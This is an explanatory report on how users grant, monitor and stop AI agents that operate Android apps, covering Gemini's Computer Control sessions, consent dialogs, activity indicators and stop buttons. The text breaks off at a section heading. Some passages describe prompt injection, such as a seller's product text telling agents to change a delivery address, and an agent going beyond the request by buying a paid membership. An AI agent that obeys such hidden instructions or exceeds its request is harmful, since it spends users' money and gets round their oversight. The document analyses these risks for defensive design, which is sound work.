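# Time-limited sessions, activity indicators and stop controls for AI agents on phones

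## How a phone agent acts, and what its user can control

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a task on a phone by reading the screen and tapping, swiping and typing in apps in place of its user. Google released one for Android phones in March 2026 as a feature of Gemini, its AI assistant, starting with six apps for food and rides. By November, the supported phones included Google's Pixel 10 series, Samsung's Galaxy S26, several Samsung foldables and an upcoming Motorola model, according to Kumari in *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels*.

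A phone agent can spend money and send messages in its user's name. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user is responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. The user has four ways to keep the agent in check: granting it permission, seeing an indicator that it is running, taking over from it and stopping it.

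### A grocery order, from request to payment

In an example from Brooks (2026), *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, a user holds down the power button over a long shopping list in her notes app and asks Gemini to fill a delivery cart with everything on it. Gemini may ask her for details and may show her a plan to confirm or correct. The first time, she also has to give permission. When Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, tried the feature in November, Singh had to consent in a small pop-up to each app Gemini would use.

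Gemini then opens the grocery app in the background, and the user can go back to her email. A card in the chat reads "Working on this task", and a system notification shows that a task is in progress. If she taps "View progress", she sees a small live view of the app, with a caption for the current step and buttons marked "Stop task" and "Take control". 9to5Google gives a typical caption from a ride booking, "Setting the pickup time".

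Gemini adds the milk and eggs to the cart, then stops. The user opens the checkout page, reviews the order and pays for it herself. Singh's order from Blinkit, an Indian grocery service, ended this way after some back-and-forth. If the user never pays, the items may stay in the cart.

Payment is the commit point of this task, the step after which nobody can simply undo the effect. The user can remove a wrong item with one tap before paying, but has to write to customer service afterward.

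This whole period is one agent session, a limited period in which an agent may operate specified apps. The session starts when permission is granted and ends when the task is completed, the session expires, the permission is revoked or the agent is stopped. The grocery app is the target app, the one the agent operates during the session.

### The loop of screenshot, decision and input

Between the request and the checkout page, the agent repeats one short cycle, which Google's *Android Computer Control* sets out for developers:

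1. The assistant captures a screenshot of the target app.
2. A model infers from the picture, and from what the user asked for, what to do next.
3. The assistant sends that action to the app as a tap, a swipe or typed text.

The app's screen changes in response, and the cycle starts again with a new screenshot. The cycle ends when the model marks the task as complete or reaches a step reserved for the user.

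A food order shows how a phone agent differs from a recorded script. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, asked Gemini to order a dish from a nearby restaurant through the delivery app Zomato. Gemini first landed on an unrelated screen about dark mode, where a fixed sequence of taps would have failed. It left that screen, searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose the right portion size and added it to the cart, along with a free dessert.

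This flexibility carries risks because the agent has only the screen to go by. If it misreads a label, it taps the wrong thing. The same model also reads both the user's request and the words on the screen, and nothing in the image itself marks which words have the user's authority and which come from a shop or a stranger.

The loop is also split between the phone, where the app runs, and the cloud, where the processing happens, as 9to5Google reported of the Pixel version. Someone who wants to halt the agent can therefore break the loop at several points, by cutting off the screenshots, discarding the inputs, or telling the model to finish. Only the last method requires the model to follow an instruction.

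### Three routes into an app

Agents reach apps through an accessibility service, Android's Computer Control framework, or functions that the apps offer. These routes differ a good deal in what the user can see.

An accessibility service is an Android facility for disabled users that lets an app read and operate other apps. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* lists Google's examples of proper use: screen readers, switch inputs, voice controls and Braille displays. An agent needs only these two abilities, reading and operating other apps, and malware exploits them too. Google's Play store rules prohibit any use of the facility that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", but allow automation that follows a fixed script written by a person. Google (2025) justified the ban by pointing to apps that change settings without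 permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

An agent installed from outside the store can still ask for the facility, whatever the store's rules. If the user has switched on Android's Advanced Protection Mode, the phone refuses it to apps whose core purpose is not accessibility. An agent that uses the facility ordinarily works on the real screen, so the user sees her own apps open and scroll and can't do much else with the phone in the meantime.

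Gemini used Computer Control for the grocery order. This Android framework lets a preinstalled assistant operate apps on a virtual display, which exists only in software, so an app can run there without occupying the real screen. Android Authority found in the code that each session gets one virtual display, plus virtual input devices that send touches and key presses.

The grocer doesn't have to change its app, but the app must be on a list that Google keeps. Siddiqui counted 114 apps on the list in the stable version of Android 17 on 12 November 2026. They included Blinkit and Zomato but not their Indian rivals Zepto and Swiggy. Each entry pairs the app's name with its signing certificate, so a counterfeit doesn't qualify. With this method, the user must open the live view to watch the agent work. Otherwise she has only a notification and whatever the agent reports.

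The remaining route, AppFunctions, doesn't use the screen. An app's developer writes functions and declares them to Android, and an agent looks them up and calls them. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes an agent that finds a noodle recipe in an email, extracts the ingredients and passes them to a function called addItemsToShoppingList. The agent can't tap the wrong button this way, but it can still pass the wrong ingredients. Android lets only authorised system assistants call other apps' functions.

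The user also cannot watch the agent act when it calls an app's function directly. In an example from *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026), a user asks for pictures of her cat, and Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app and shows the photos in the chat without opening the gallery. This is harmless with cat pictures, but less clearly so with a function that sends a message. According to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, the system passes the target app an empty name for the caller from the Android release code-named Cinnamon Bun onward, so the app cannot tell the user which agent called it.

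utzcoz (2026), reading Android's source code in March, found no cross-references between AppFunctions and Computer Control. A developer who builds an indicator or a stop button for one of them should not assume that it covers the other.

The user doesn't choose the route. Google has Gemini use a connected app wherever it can, meaning an app linked to Gemini through functions or the app's own servers, and screen automation doesn't work on these apps. The same request, "add eggs to my cart", may therefore produce a live window with one shop and a line of text with another.

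### Four things that can go wrong

In the simplest kind of failure, the agent misreads the request or the screen without anyone trying to mislead it. Google's list of such mistakes for Gemini includes tapping the wrong button, adding the wrong quantity, forgetting an item and confirming that a task is done when it isn't. In the grocery order, the agent might buy twelve cartons of eggs when the user wanted twelve eggs.

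In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. For example, a dishonest seller could write in a product description that AI agents should change the delivery address. Google warns of changed delivery addresses, orders placed without the user's confirmation, and messages sent through an app's chat. The instructions may be invisible to the user, even one looking at the same page.

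An agent can also go beyond the user's request when no attacker is involved and it has misread nothing. For example, an agent asked to buy groceries might sign the user up for the shop's paid membership to get free delivery. The line between overreach and a mistake is blurry, and Google classes an unauthorised purchase as a mistake. The distinction still matters to designers because an agent that reads screens more accurately will make fewer mistakes but may not overreach any less. Restraining overreach takes a limit on what the agent may do.

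A user may also forget about a session, even if the agent is working perfectly. Gemini continues in the background after the user closes the chat, so she can leave the house and not think about her grocery order again. Google says that an automation stops as soon as the task is finished, but this does not help if the task never finishes because the shop is out of eggs or the agent is waiting for an answer.

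### The four controls

A grant is the user's permission for an agent to operate specified apps. It may cover a single session or last until the user revokes it. Android already offers short-lived consent through one-time permissions, which expire soon after the user leaves the app that requested them. For Gemini's screen automation, the user can choose to always allow it, be asked every time, or refuse. 9to5Google found that "Ask every time" was the default in a test version of Android.

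An activity indicator is a mark on the screen, such as a dot, chip or notification, that shows something is running or using a sensor. Android has long required foreground services, a type of background process, to show a notification. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises a chip for Gemini at the top of the screen that the user cannot dismiss. Users may still miss an active indicator because they have grown used to seeing it (habituation) or because another app has drawn a window over it (an overlay).

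In a takeover, the user takes direct control of the agent's task, either by choice or at the agent's request. Gemini may request a takeover for passwords, payment details, sign-ins, new accounts and final transactions. A confirmation requires less of the user. The agent must get an answer to a question before it takes a particular step, and then it continues by itself. Google intends Gemini to ask for confirmation before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address.

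A stop control, or kill switch, immediately ends the agent's ability to act, without needing its cooperation. Typing "please stop" into the chat doesn't qualify, because the agent could misread it like any other message. Whether a "Stop task" button qualifies depends on where it interrupts the agent's loop.

| Control | Honest mistake | Prompt injection | Action beyond the request | Forgotten session |
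|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Misses mistakes inside a target app | Confines the damage to the target apps | Blocks other apps, misses extra steps in the target app | Ends it, if the grant expires |
| Activity indicator | Shows that the agent is active, not that it is wrong | Same limit | Same limit | Catches it, if the user notices |
| Takeover and confirmation | Catch what is visible when the user looks | Fail if the agent no longer asks and the user doesn't step in | Catch it only if the extra step prompts a question or the user is watching | A task that waits for the user goes no further, but stays open |
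| Stop control | Works once the user sees the mistake | Works once the user sees the effect | Works once the user sees the step | Works once something reminds the user |

Prompt injection is the hardest case in the table. Even if a grant confines the agent to the grocery app, that app holds a saved card, a home address and a chat with the courier, all of which an attacker could use. Requests for takeover and confirmation offer less protection than they seem to when they depend on the agent to raise them. Google says only that Gemini "may pause" and "aims to ask". An agent that has accepted a hidden instruction to order without asking will skip the confirmation. A check that the phone or the shop enforces, such as a fingerprint before payment, doesn't depend on the agent to request it.

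The stop control has an entry in every column, but the user always has to see a reason to use it first. She also has to see it before the commit point, since stopping the agent doesn't cancel an order it has already placed. Google accordingly advises that "Monitoring your tasks is the most important way to protect against risk". Yet *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Google's post announcing the feature, presents it as working in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone", and puts "Supervise closely" in a footnote. A user can't watch the agent closely and use her phone for other things for long. The grant is the only control that doesn't need her attention once she has given it. The agent stays within the listed apps while she looks elsewhere, and if the grant has an expiry, the agent loses access even if she forgets about the groceries.

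## Granting control for one task and making it expire

The designer of a grant has to decide which apps the agent may operate, what it may do in them, how long its access lasts, and what ends that access early. For the grocery order, a tight grant would cover only the grocery app, let the agent fill the cart but not pay, and expire after ten minutes or when the cart is full, whichever comes first. Android's grant for agents is looser. Android's older rules for location, cameras, microphones and screen recording include several kinds of expiry, some of which would suit an agent better than others.

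### Permissions for "only this time"

Since Android 11, an app that asks for the user's location, microphone or camera brings up a dialog with a button marked "Only this time". Suppose the user taps it for a taxi app that wants her location. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, part of Google's documentation for app makers, her choice works like this:

1. The taxi app can read her location while it is on the screen.
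2. When she switches to another app, the taxi app keeps its access for "a short period of time".
3. If the taxi app started a foreground service while it was on the screen, it keeps its access until that service stops, however long she stays away.
4. Once the access has lapsed, the app has to ask her again.

Google doesn't specify how long the short period before a one-time permission expires lasts. CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020) puts it at less than a minute, based on a developer's test of Android 11. The post first attributed cancelled alarms to the expiry, then traced them to a programming tool, so the figure is only a rough guide for current phones.

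The foreground service in step 3 matters most for agents. A navigation app needs the user's location while her screen is off, so Android lets the service prolong the permission, and the app decides how long "this time" lasts. A phone agent works in the background by design and would always have a reason to keep its service running. If Android applied the same rule to agents, an agent's access would last as long as the agent stayed busy.

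Revoking the permission in settings is stricter. The app loses access even while its foreground service is running, and Android terminates the app's process. The app has to ask again when the user next opens it and uses the feature. CommonsWare's *Permission Permutations* describes "Only this time" as an automated version of this revocation.

Since Android 13, an app can also give up a permission it holds. Android then waits for a safe moment to end the app's processes, usually after the app has spent a long time in the background. An agent could use this to give up permissions after a task, but it is too slow to serve as a stop control.

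### Permissions that nobody uses

Android also resets an app's sensitive permissions if the app goes unused for "a few months" and was built for Android 11 or later. According to Android Developers, this has the same effect as the user choosing "Deny" in the settings.

This rule takes effect months too late to help with a forgotten grocery order. It might still help with a standing grant that the user gave an agent in spring and no longer wants in autumn, but Android tracks use of the app that holds the permission, not the apps the agent controls. With a phone agent, the app holding the permission is the assistant, which she may open every day for timers and the weather. Android would then never treat the assistant as unused, even if it hadn't touched her grocery app since April. A reset designed for agents would have to count from the last agent session in each target app.

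### Fresh consent for each screen capture

Android is much stricter about recording or casting the screen, which is closer to what an agent does. An app must get the user's consent before every capture session, according to Android Developers' *Media projection*. When the user agrees, the app receives a token that can start only one capture. On Android 14 and later, using the token again causes a security error.

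Since Android 14, the user can also choose to share only one app's window, which leaves out her notifications and the status bar. An ordinary app must run a foreground service for the whole capture. It may also need to draw its own buttons on top of the screen. According to Android Developers' *MediaProjectionManager*, if the app has requested permission to do this and the user hasn't refused it, Android grants it automatically, but only until the capture stops.

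Four events can end a capture:

- The user stops it, in the app or through a chip in the status bar.
- The screen locks.
- Another capture starts.
- The app's process dies.

Google added the prominent chip and the automatic stop when the phone locks in the first quarterly update to Android 15 because "users don't realize their device screen is being shared", which had allowed thieves to see financial information. A stop works without the app's cooperation. When the user withdraws the token, the system stops supplying pictures and sound, and an app that keeps recording gets black video or silence, according to Android Developers.

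The lock rule works well without a time limit because phones usually lock soon after their owners put them down. It would not suit an agent meant to fill a shopping cart while the phone is in the user's pocket. A designer who drops the rule for that reason needs another way to end sessions the user has forgotten.

### The dialog for Computer Control

Computer Control applies some of these ideas to agents. To start a session, an assistant must hold a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which Android gives only to apps signed with approved certificates. It must also be the phone's current assistant, according to Android Developers' *VirtualDeviceManager*, so a second approved assistant can't start a session.

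The assistant then requests a session for up to six target apps, which it operates one after another. Android shows the user a dialog with the choices "Allow", "Don't allow" and "Always allow". *Computer Control Session Consent Dialog* (Komsiyski, 2025), a change to Android's source code, put this dialog in a separate system app. That app passes the user's answer to Android, so Android doesn't rely on the assistant to report it.

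"Allow" covers only one session, but the label doesn't indicate this. A user who knows "Only this time" from the camera dialog might reasonably assume that plain "Allow" is permanent. A label such as "Allow for this task" would be clearer.

A refusal seems to be just as short-lived. In utzcoz's reading of the code, "Don't allow" makes the request fail, and only "Always allow" changes the stored setting. By contrast, a second "Deny" for location or the camera stops the app from bringing up the dialog again.

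Gemini's settings control whether she sees this dialog. "Ask every time" shows it for each new session, "Always allow" lets Gemini start sessions without it, and "Do not allow" turns off screen automation.

9to5Google found the same three options in Android's own settings, under "Special app access". Gemini can still act in some apps after a user chooses "Do not allow". Google notes that she can still use connected apps, which have their own settings.

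### Which apps, and which actions

The list of apps in the request limits a session only if Android enforces it, and the developers have changed whether it does. Ramin's *Update ComputerControl Activity policy* restricted an agent to the apps named when the session began. Komsiyski's *Allow launching applications not pre-declared in ComputerControlSession* later lifted the restriction as "a temporary change" until Android had per-app consent. In that version, the user had agreed to automation in general, and an agent that started in her grocery app could go on to open others.

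By September 2026, the official reference required phones to get the user's consent for each target app and each agent. Phones must also have a settings screen for managing these choices, and manufacturers may shorten Google's list of permitted apps but not lengthen it. Singh saw a pop-up for each app in November, which is consistent with the consent rule. The new consent requirement removes the stated reason for the temporary change. Anyone who relies on the limit should still test it by asking an agent with permission for one app to open another.

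Computer Control has no equivalent limit on actions. Once the user has allowed the grocery app, the agent can tap anything in it, including the button that places the order. Google says it designed Gemini to keep to the apps and actions a task needs, but inside an allowed app this depends on Gemini's own judgement.

A firmer limit is hard to build because the agent sends Android each tap as a pair of coordinates. The system can't distinguish "Add to cart" from "Pay now" by coordinates alone. The grocer would have to mark the sensitive buttons, but Google promotes Computer Control as requiring no changes from the grocer. AppFunctions makes the limit easier to build, since an agent can call only the functions that a developer has declared. A grocer could offer a function for adding items and none for paying, but then the grocer would set the limit and the user couldn't change it.

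### One session or five, and for how long

Google's guide to Computer Control states that the system allows one active session at a time. However, e Foundation's *Primitive enforcement of session limit*, a 2025 code change in a public copy of Android's source, sets the maximum at five, so a sixth request fails. The limit was still five when utzcoz read the code in March 2026. Google's help page for Gemini mentions a limit on simultaneous tasks but doesn't give the number.

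Both figures may have been right when they were written. The code has a note beside the five to make the number configurable, so Google or a phone maker may have lowered it to one since. It is unclear which limit current phones enforce, so it is safer to design the other controls for several sessions. A user who taps "Stop" knows what she is stopping if only one session can run, but with five, the indicator has to show how many agents are at work, and the stop control has to either name one of them or end them all.

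The sources agree more on duration, because none of them, including Google's guide, gives a maximum length for a session. A comment in e Foundation's *Address AI-suggested improvements to documentation* gives two example rules for opening a session, a cap on the number of sessions and a refusal while the phone is locked, and neither concerns time. In utzcoz's account, a session closes when the assistant closes it, the assistant's process dies, or the system ends it. The timers utzcoz describes for Computer Control run for two or three seconds and signal to the agent that the screen has settled after a tap. Gemini does have a daily limit, but it applies to the number of requests rather than to time.

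A Computer Control session therefore appears to end when the task ends or is stopped, not after a fixed time. A timer is still possible, because "the system decides" could cover one and Google could run another on its servers. Google may also add a limit later, since Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still called Computer Control "an upcoming Android API" in August 2026. Until then, designers can't count on Android to close a session while the agent waits for an answer.

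### How "Always allow" undoes expiry

When the user taps "Always allow", Android stores her answer and skips the dialog whenever the agent requests another session. Each session still ends with its task, but the agent keeps its permission to open new ones.

Under "Allow", a session needs a request from the agent and an answer from the user, while under "Always allow" it needs only the request. In utzcoz's account, Android checks the assistant's permission and the stored answer, but doesn't check whether the user has asked for anything. Suppose the assistant summarises a user's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to order from the grocery app. If the assistant follows it, "Ask every time" would show her a puzzling question before the agent could do anything in the app. With "Always allow", her first sign of trouble would be the notification that a task was in progress.

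The button spares someone who orders lunch through an agent every working day about 250 dialogs a year. Asking for consent for each app also limits the damage, since a standing grant for the lunch app need not cover her bank. As a compromise, a standing grant could expire after a period without a session in that app, for example 30 days. Her regular lunch orders would keep renewing that grant, while one she had tried once and forgotten would expire.

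Google's current approach is to let users review what they have allowed. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported a new "Agents" page in a test version of Android in August. The page's description said it would list agents that "can access info or take actions within apps", but the page was still empty. An expiry date also protects users who have forgotten that they agreed and so would not look for such a page.

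### The accessibility grant stays on

If an agent uses an accessibility service, the user switches the service on in the phone's settings, and it stays on until somebody switches it off. Cobrowse, a company that sells remote-control software for customer support, tells developers that this step "only has to be done the very first time". Developers can add a consent request for each remote session, but the request comes from Cobrowse's software, and the access granted through Android remains in place between sessions. An agent's maker could add a time limit in the same way, but the user would be relying on the agent to observe it.

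Combining the accessibility service, which doesn't expire, with a permission that does can give users a false sense of safety. Google's early phone-agent prototype, part of its Project Astra, used screen capture to see and the accessibility service to tap, according to Android Authority. On a current phone, locking the screen would end the capture but leave the accessibility service on, and the agent could still use that service to read other apps. The user has to switch off the service itself to be sure that its access has ended.

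### What an employer can block

Companies that manage their employees' phones have some say over these grants. In March 2026 utzcoz found no way for them to control Computer Control. Android 17 added one in June, according to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026), a guide for administrators. What they can do depends on how they manage the phone:

- On an employee's own phone with a work profile, a separate area for company apps, Android blocks agents from automating the apps in that profile by default.
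- On a company-owned phone with a personal area, the administrator can switch automation off in the personal area too.
- On a phone that the company manages completely, Android allows automation unless the administrator switches it off.

The default on fully managed phones is the one most likely to surprise an employer. The setting is also hard to find because Android reuses an older policy, one meant for streaming apps to nearby devices. In June, Google's standard management interface had no field for it, so an employer needed management software that could call the function directly. AppFunctions has its own switch, introduced in Android 16, so an administrator who wants no agents has to set both.

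Gemini's screen automation doesn't work for someone signed in with a work, school or supervised Google Account. This restriction doesn't protect a company phone if the employee has signed in with a personal account.

An administrator could also disable the system app that shows the consent dialog. This would probably prevent users from granting consent, but Bayton's *Virtual Device Manager* warns against doing it without testing because it might have other effects. None of these switches sets a time limit, so an employer can use them to forbid agents but not to allow ten-minute sessions.

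### Choosing a time limit

A designer choosing a time limit has to weigh the risk of cutting off legitimate tasks against the risk of leaving forgotten sessions open. The following example shows how to do this with assumed figures, which a real team would replace with measurements from its own agent.

Assume 1,000 honest tasks, timed from the user's consent to the agent's last step and including the time that the agent spends waiting for her answers:

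- 300 take up to 2 minutes
- 400 take between 2 and 5 minutes
- 200 take between 5 and 10 minutes
- 70 take between 10 and 20 minutes
- 20 take between 20 and 40 minutes
- 10 take between 40 and 60 minutes

We also assume that for every 1,000 such tasks, users forget 10 further sessions, which never finish by themselves. A limit cuts off every honest task that takes longer than the limit. Each forgotten session stays open until the limit, so the 10 sessions are open for a total of ten times the limit.

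| Time limit (all figures assumed) | Honest tasks cut off, out of 1,000 | One forgotten session stays open for | Ten forgotten sessions, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 700 | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 30 | 20 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 10 | 40 minutes | 400 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 60 minutes | 600 minutes |
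| None | 0 | 14 hours, if she starts it at 6 p.m. and finds it at 8 a.m. | 140 hours |

Each row is best compared with the next. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 minutes saves 200 honest tasks and adds 50 minutes of forgotten access, or 15 seconds per task saved. Raising it from 10 to 20 minutes adds about 86 seconds per task saved, and raising it from 20 to 40 adds 10 minutes per task, because only 20 more tasks benefit. With these figures, a limit between 10 and 20 minutes looks sensible. Having no limit is hard to defend, since every honest task finishes within an hour.

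When the time is up, the system could pause the agent and ask the user whether it may continue, rather than end the task. With a 10-minute limit, users would then see 100 questions instead of 100 broken tasks. If a user had forgotten a session and didn't answer, it would close.

A designer could also end the session after a period of inactivity. If the agent fills the cart by minute 4 and then waits for the user to pay, a 5-minute idle limit closes the session at minute 9, well before a 20-minute fixed limit would. But an idle limit won't stop an agent that keeps acting, for example by repeatedly searching for eggs that are out of stock, because every tap restarts the count. One-time permissions have the same weakness, since a foreground service can prolong them. The session therefore also needs a fixed limit that starts at the moment of consent and that only the user can extend. Android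 has to enforce this limit, because an agent that has accepted a hidden instruction could ignore one it enforced itself.

Even the shortest limit in the table gives little protection against such an instruction, because an agent that can fill a cart in two minutes can also place an order in that time. Reducing the list of apps the agent can use gives more protection than shortening the time limit.

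## What camera indicators and foreground-service notifications teach about design

A user who has let an agent into her grocery app still needs to know when it is working there. Phones already revealed hidden activity in two ways, with a small mark when an app uses the camera or microphone and a notification when an app keeps running in the background. Agent indicators borrow from both. Android Authority compared the agent indicator Google announced in 2026 to the camera and microphone marks, and Gemini also posts a notification while it works.

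### How the camera and microphone indicators work

iOS shows a coloured dot in the status bar whenever an app uses the camera or microphone, according to Ubergizmo (2021). Fixwires reports that in iOS 14 the dot is orange for the microphone and green for the camera. Android 12 later adopted the idea but used small microphone and camera icons, so users don't have to learn a colour code. The Record (2021) described the icons as much easier to spot than Apple's orange dot. This advantage is brief because the icons soon shrink to a dot too.

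Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, a guide for phone makers, sets out what happens when an app wants to record sound:

1. The app asks Android for sound from the microphone.
2. Android checks the app's permission and, if the app has it, notes the use in a log called app ops.
3. Android passes the sound to the app.
4. System UI, the part of Android that draws the status bar, picks up the new log entry and shows the icon.

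An app can't suppress the microphone icon because Android draws it. The app must request audio to receive it, and that request creates the log entry. The icon appears even when the app fills the whole screen, according to Android Developers' *Explain access to more sensitive information*. The Android Open Source Project describes the feature as mandatory for all phone makers.

System UI also shows no icon if the user has muted the microphone or switched off the camera. The icon therefore means that an app is receiving sound or pictures, not just that it requested them.

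Phone calls use a separate path to the microphone, so the software that handles them has to report its own microphone use. An agent indicator would have to cover three paths: accessibility services, Computer Control and AppFunctions.

### How long the mark and the record last

The icon or dot stays for as long as the app uses the sensor, and for at least five seconds. If a game listens to the microphone for one second, the indicator still stays for five. If the user opens Quick Settings and taps the indicator, a dialog names the game and the sensor. A use counts as recent for 15 seconds, so the dialog can still name the game after it stops listening.

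The dialog lists every app using the camera or microphone at that moment, but only one app under recent use, even if several used a sensor in those 15 seconds. Android 17 added a location indicator with longer times of 10 and 20 seconds, and its dialog lists all the recent apps.

Someone who looks at her phone a minute later has to use the Privacy Dashboard, a settings screen added in Android 12. The Record reported that it shows a timeline of location, microphone and camera use over the past 24 hours. The entries presumably come from the same app-op log, which tracks whether a use is still going on and how many requests the app has made.

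An app's developer can add an explanation to the app's dashboard entry, and the user can read it by tapping an icon beside the app's name. The system records microphone use itself, so a dishonest developer can lie about why the app used the microphone but not about whether it did. A log of agent activity could also keep the system's record separate from any explanation supplied for it. Google has announced a version of the dashboard that covers AI activity, but had not released it by 31 August 2026, according to Android Authority.

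### The notification that an app must post

Android rarely kills an app to free memory while the app is running a foreground service, such as music playback, but in return the app must show a notification. The app creates this notification itself, whereas Android displays the camera icon.

CommonsWare's *Notifications, Foreground Services, and Android 4.3* (2013) describes apps that ran foreground services with no visible notification by giving Android an invalid one. Google considered crashing these apps, but instead had Android 4.3 post a notification for them. From that version on, users also couldn't block foreground-service notifications.

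Android 8 began stopping ordinary background services a few minutes after the user leaves the app, so an app with longer work usually needs a foreground service or a scheduled job. An app that requests a foreground service has five seconds to show the notification. If it misses the deadline, Android stops the service and declares the app unresponsive, according to Android Developers. More recent documentation gives the deadline as "a few seconds".

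A five-second notification delay does no harm for a music player, but an agent that taps every two seconds could tap twice before its notification appeared. A stricter rule would suit agents better. Android could discard an agent's taps until the indicator is on the screen.

### How the notification became optional

Android 8 also posted its own notice about apps running in the background, and this one annoyed people. 9to5Google's *Here’s how to kill Android Oreo’s annoying ‘running in the background’ notification* (2017) called it a great idea in theory but "unwanted clutter" in practice, and recommended a free app made solely to hide it. Android Central's *How to hide 'Apps are running in the background' notification on Oreo* complained that it only confirmed that a music player was playing music. The notice never went away for someone with a permanent VPN connection.

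Google gave in within months. Android Police (2017) found that a preview of Android 8.1 changed the wording to "using battery" and let users turn the notice off. Android Authority reported that users still couldn't swipe the notice away, but could long-press it to bring up a switch to hide it.

Later versions loosened the rules for the apps' own notifications:

- Android 12 began to delay some of them, though those with buttons still appear at once, as do those for calls, navigation, media playback and screen capture.
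- Android 13 let users swipe them away by default, although a developer could still prevent this.
- Android 13 also required newly installed apps to get permission before posting notifications, and an app can run a foreground service without that permission.
- Android 14 took away most developers' power to prevent the swipe.

Google's reason for the permission was to help users "focus on the notifications that are most important to them". Android 14 lets users dismiss foreground-service notifications, with some exceptions listed in Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. Users can't swipe these notifications away while the phone is locked, "Clear all" doesn't remove them, and those for calls, media and company management software stay fixed. Agents aren't among the exceptions, so an agent's maker who wants an indicator that users can't dismiss has to get it from the system.

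Swiping away a foreground-service notification doesn't stop the service. A user who swipes away "Working on your order" might reasonably think she has cancelled the order.

The camera indicator has not been scaled back in this way, probably because it takes up a few pixels and disappears soon after the app stops using the camera. The background notice took up a line for as long as the VPN ran. A ten-minute grocery order is more like a video call, and users may well tolerate a mark that stays on screen throughout. An agent that watches for cheap flights all week is more like the VPN, and showing the same mark all that time is likely to bring back the complaints of 2017.

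### The list of active apps

Once users could hide the notifications, Google needed another place to show what was running. Android 13 added the Task Manager, a list headed "Active apps" that opens from the bottom of the notification drawer. It includes apps whose notifications the user has blocked or dismissed, and most entries have a Stop button.

Google moved the information from a place where users would see it without looking to one where they have to look for it. Android Open Source Project's *Task Manager* describes the position as "subtle", so that it doesn't get in the way of important notifications, and lets phone makers change the design. A list that users have to open is reasonable for battery use, because a low battery prompts them to check it. A user whose agent is about to place the wrong order gets no such prompt.

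Android sends users one reminder to look at the list if an app runs a foreground service for at least 20 hours out of 24, according to Android Developers' *Foreground Services (FGS) Task Manager*. If a user started an agent session at 6 p.m. and forgot about it, the reminder would come no earlier than 2 p.m. the next day.

### What Stop does to an app

When the user taps Stop, Android removes the whole app from memory, including its foreground service. It also removes the service's notification, closes the screens the user had open in the app and ends any media playback.

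According to Android Developers' *Handle user-initiated stopping of apps running foreground services*, Android sends an app no message when the user taps the button to stop it, and the app can learn why it stopped only after it starts again. When an app reaches Android 15's limit of six hours of data-transfer services in a day, however, Android notifies the service and gives it a few seconds to stop itself.

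An agent's stop control should stop the agent immediately, without warning it first. A few seconds' warning would help a file transfer close its files, but it could also give an agent time for one more tap, which might place an order. The drawback of an immediate stop is that the agent can't tidy up or report how far it got.

Tapping Stop also leaves the app's scheduled jobs and alarms in place. Suppose an assistant has scheduled a job to check on the grocery cart in ten minutes, and the user taps Stop. This ends the assistant's process and, by utzcoz's account of the code, closes any Computer Control session. The job still runs ten minutes later, and if the user once chose "Always allow", the assistant can then open a new session without asking. To stop an agent for good, the system would also have to cancel its scheduled work or withdraw its permission to start sessions.

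The list can also lead the user to stop the wrong app. If the grocery app is tracking an earlier delivery, it may appear beside the assistant. Stopping the grocery app would interrupt the task, but the agent could open it again.

### The exemption for preinstalled apps

According to Android Developers, Android hides system-level and emergency apps from the list of active apps. It lists the phone dialer, apps that have to run all the time and an employer's management software, but without a Stop button. Stopping the dialer, for example, could cut off an emergency call.

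The exemption covers more than these examples. Ji's *Expose the bg restriction exemption list as an internal API* tied the Task Manager to Android's existing list of apps exempt from battery restrictions, which also includes VPNs, apps that serve a paired device such as a watch, and any app that the phone maker has exempted in advance. At one point, users who had lifted an app's battery limits themselves also lost its Stop button. Ji's *Show the stop button in the task manager for user allowlisted apps* restored it.

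This matters for phone agents because Computer Control accepts only preinstalled assistants. Ji's list does not exempt assistants as such, but a phone maker that exempts one from battery restrictions also removes its stop button. Android Open Source Project's *Apps can opt in to be stoppable in the task manager* (2024) acknowledged that users had "no way to stop such apps", even where stopping them was harmless. It gave phone makers a list, empty by default, on which to name system apps that users may stop. e Foundation's copy of the code shows that the developers later removed the switch for turning this feature off.

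The camera indicator has a similar gap. According to Android's guide, System UI shows the icon after establishing that the app isn't a system app. That rule makes sense if the aim is to expose third-party apps, but an agent indicator built on it could leave out the preinstalled assistant, the app it most needs to cover. An evaluator can check both points on a real phone by starting a task, looking for the indicator, and then opening the list of active apps to see whether the assistant appears with a stop button. If the assistant doesn't use a foreground service for the task, it won't be in the list.

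### Declaring what a service is for

Since Android 14, an app built for that version also has to declare what each foreground service does. Android Developers lists 13 types, including camera, location, media playback and phone call. Android checks some of these declarations. A location service, for instance, won't start unless the app already has permission to access the user's location. Google also requires developers to declare the types when they submit an app to the Play Store.

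None of Android's 13 foreground-service types is for agents. A developer whose agent fits no other type would have to choose "special use" and explain the purpose in free text for the store's reviewers to read. Android grants the permissions for these types automatically, and users can't revoke them.

One type of foreground service, the "short service", may run for about three minutes after it enters the foreground. It can restart the timer only under certain conditions, such as when the user can see the app. Android already enforces this fixed limit, as it would have to for agent sessions.

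A foreground-service type for agents would show reviewers that an app contains an agent, but it wouldn't distinguish harmless steps from costly ones, because developers declare types when they build the app, before anyone knows whether the agent will look up the price of eggs or buy them.

### What an on-off mark leaves out

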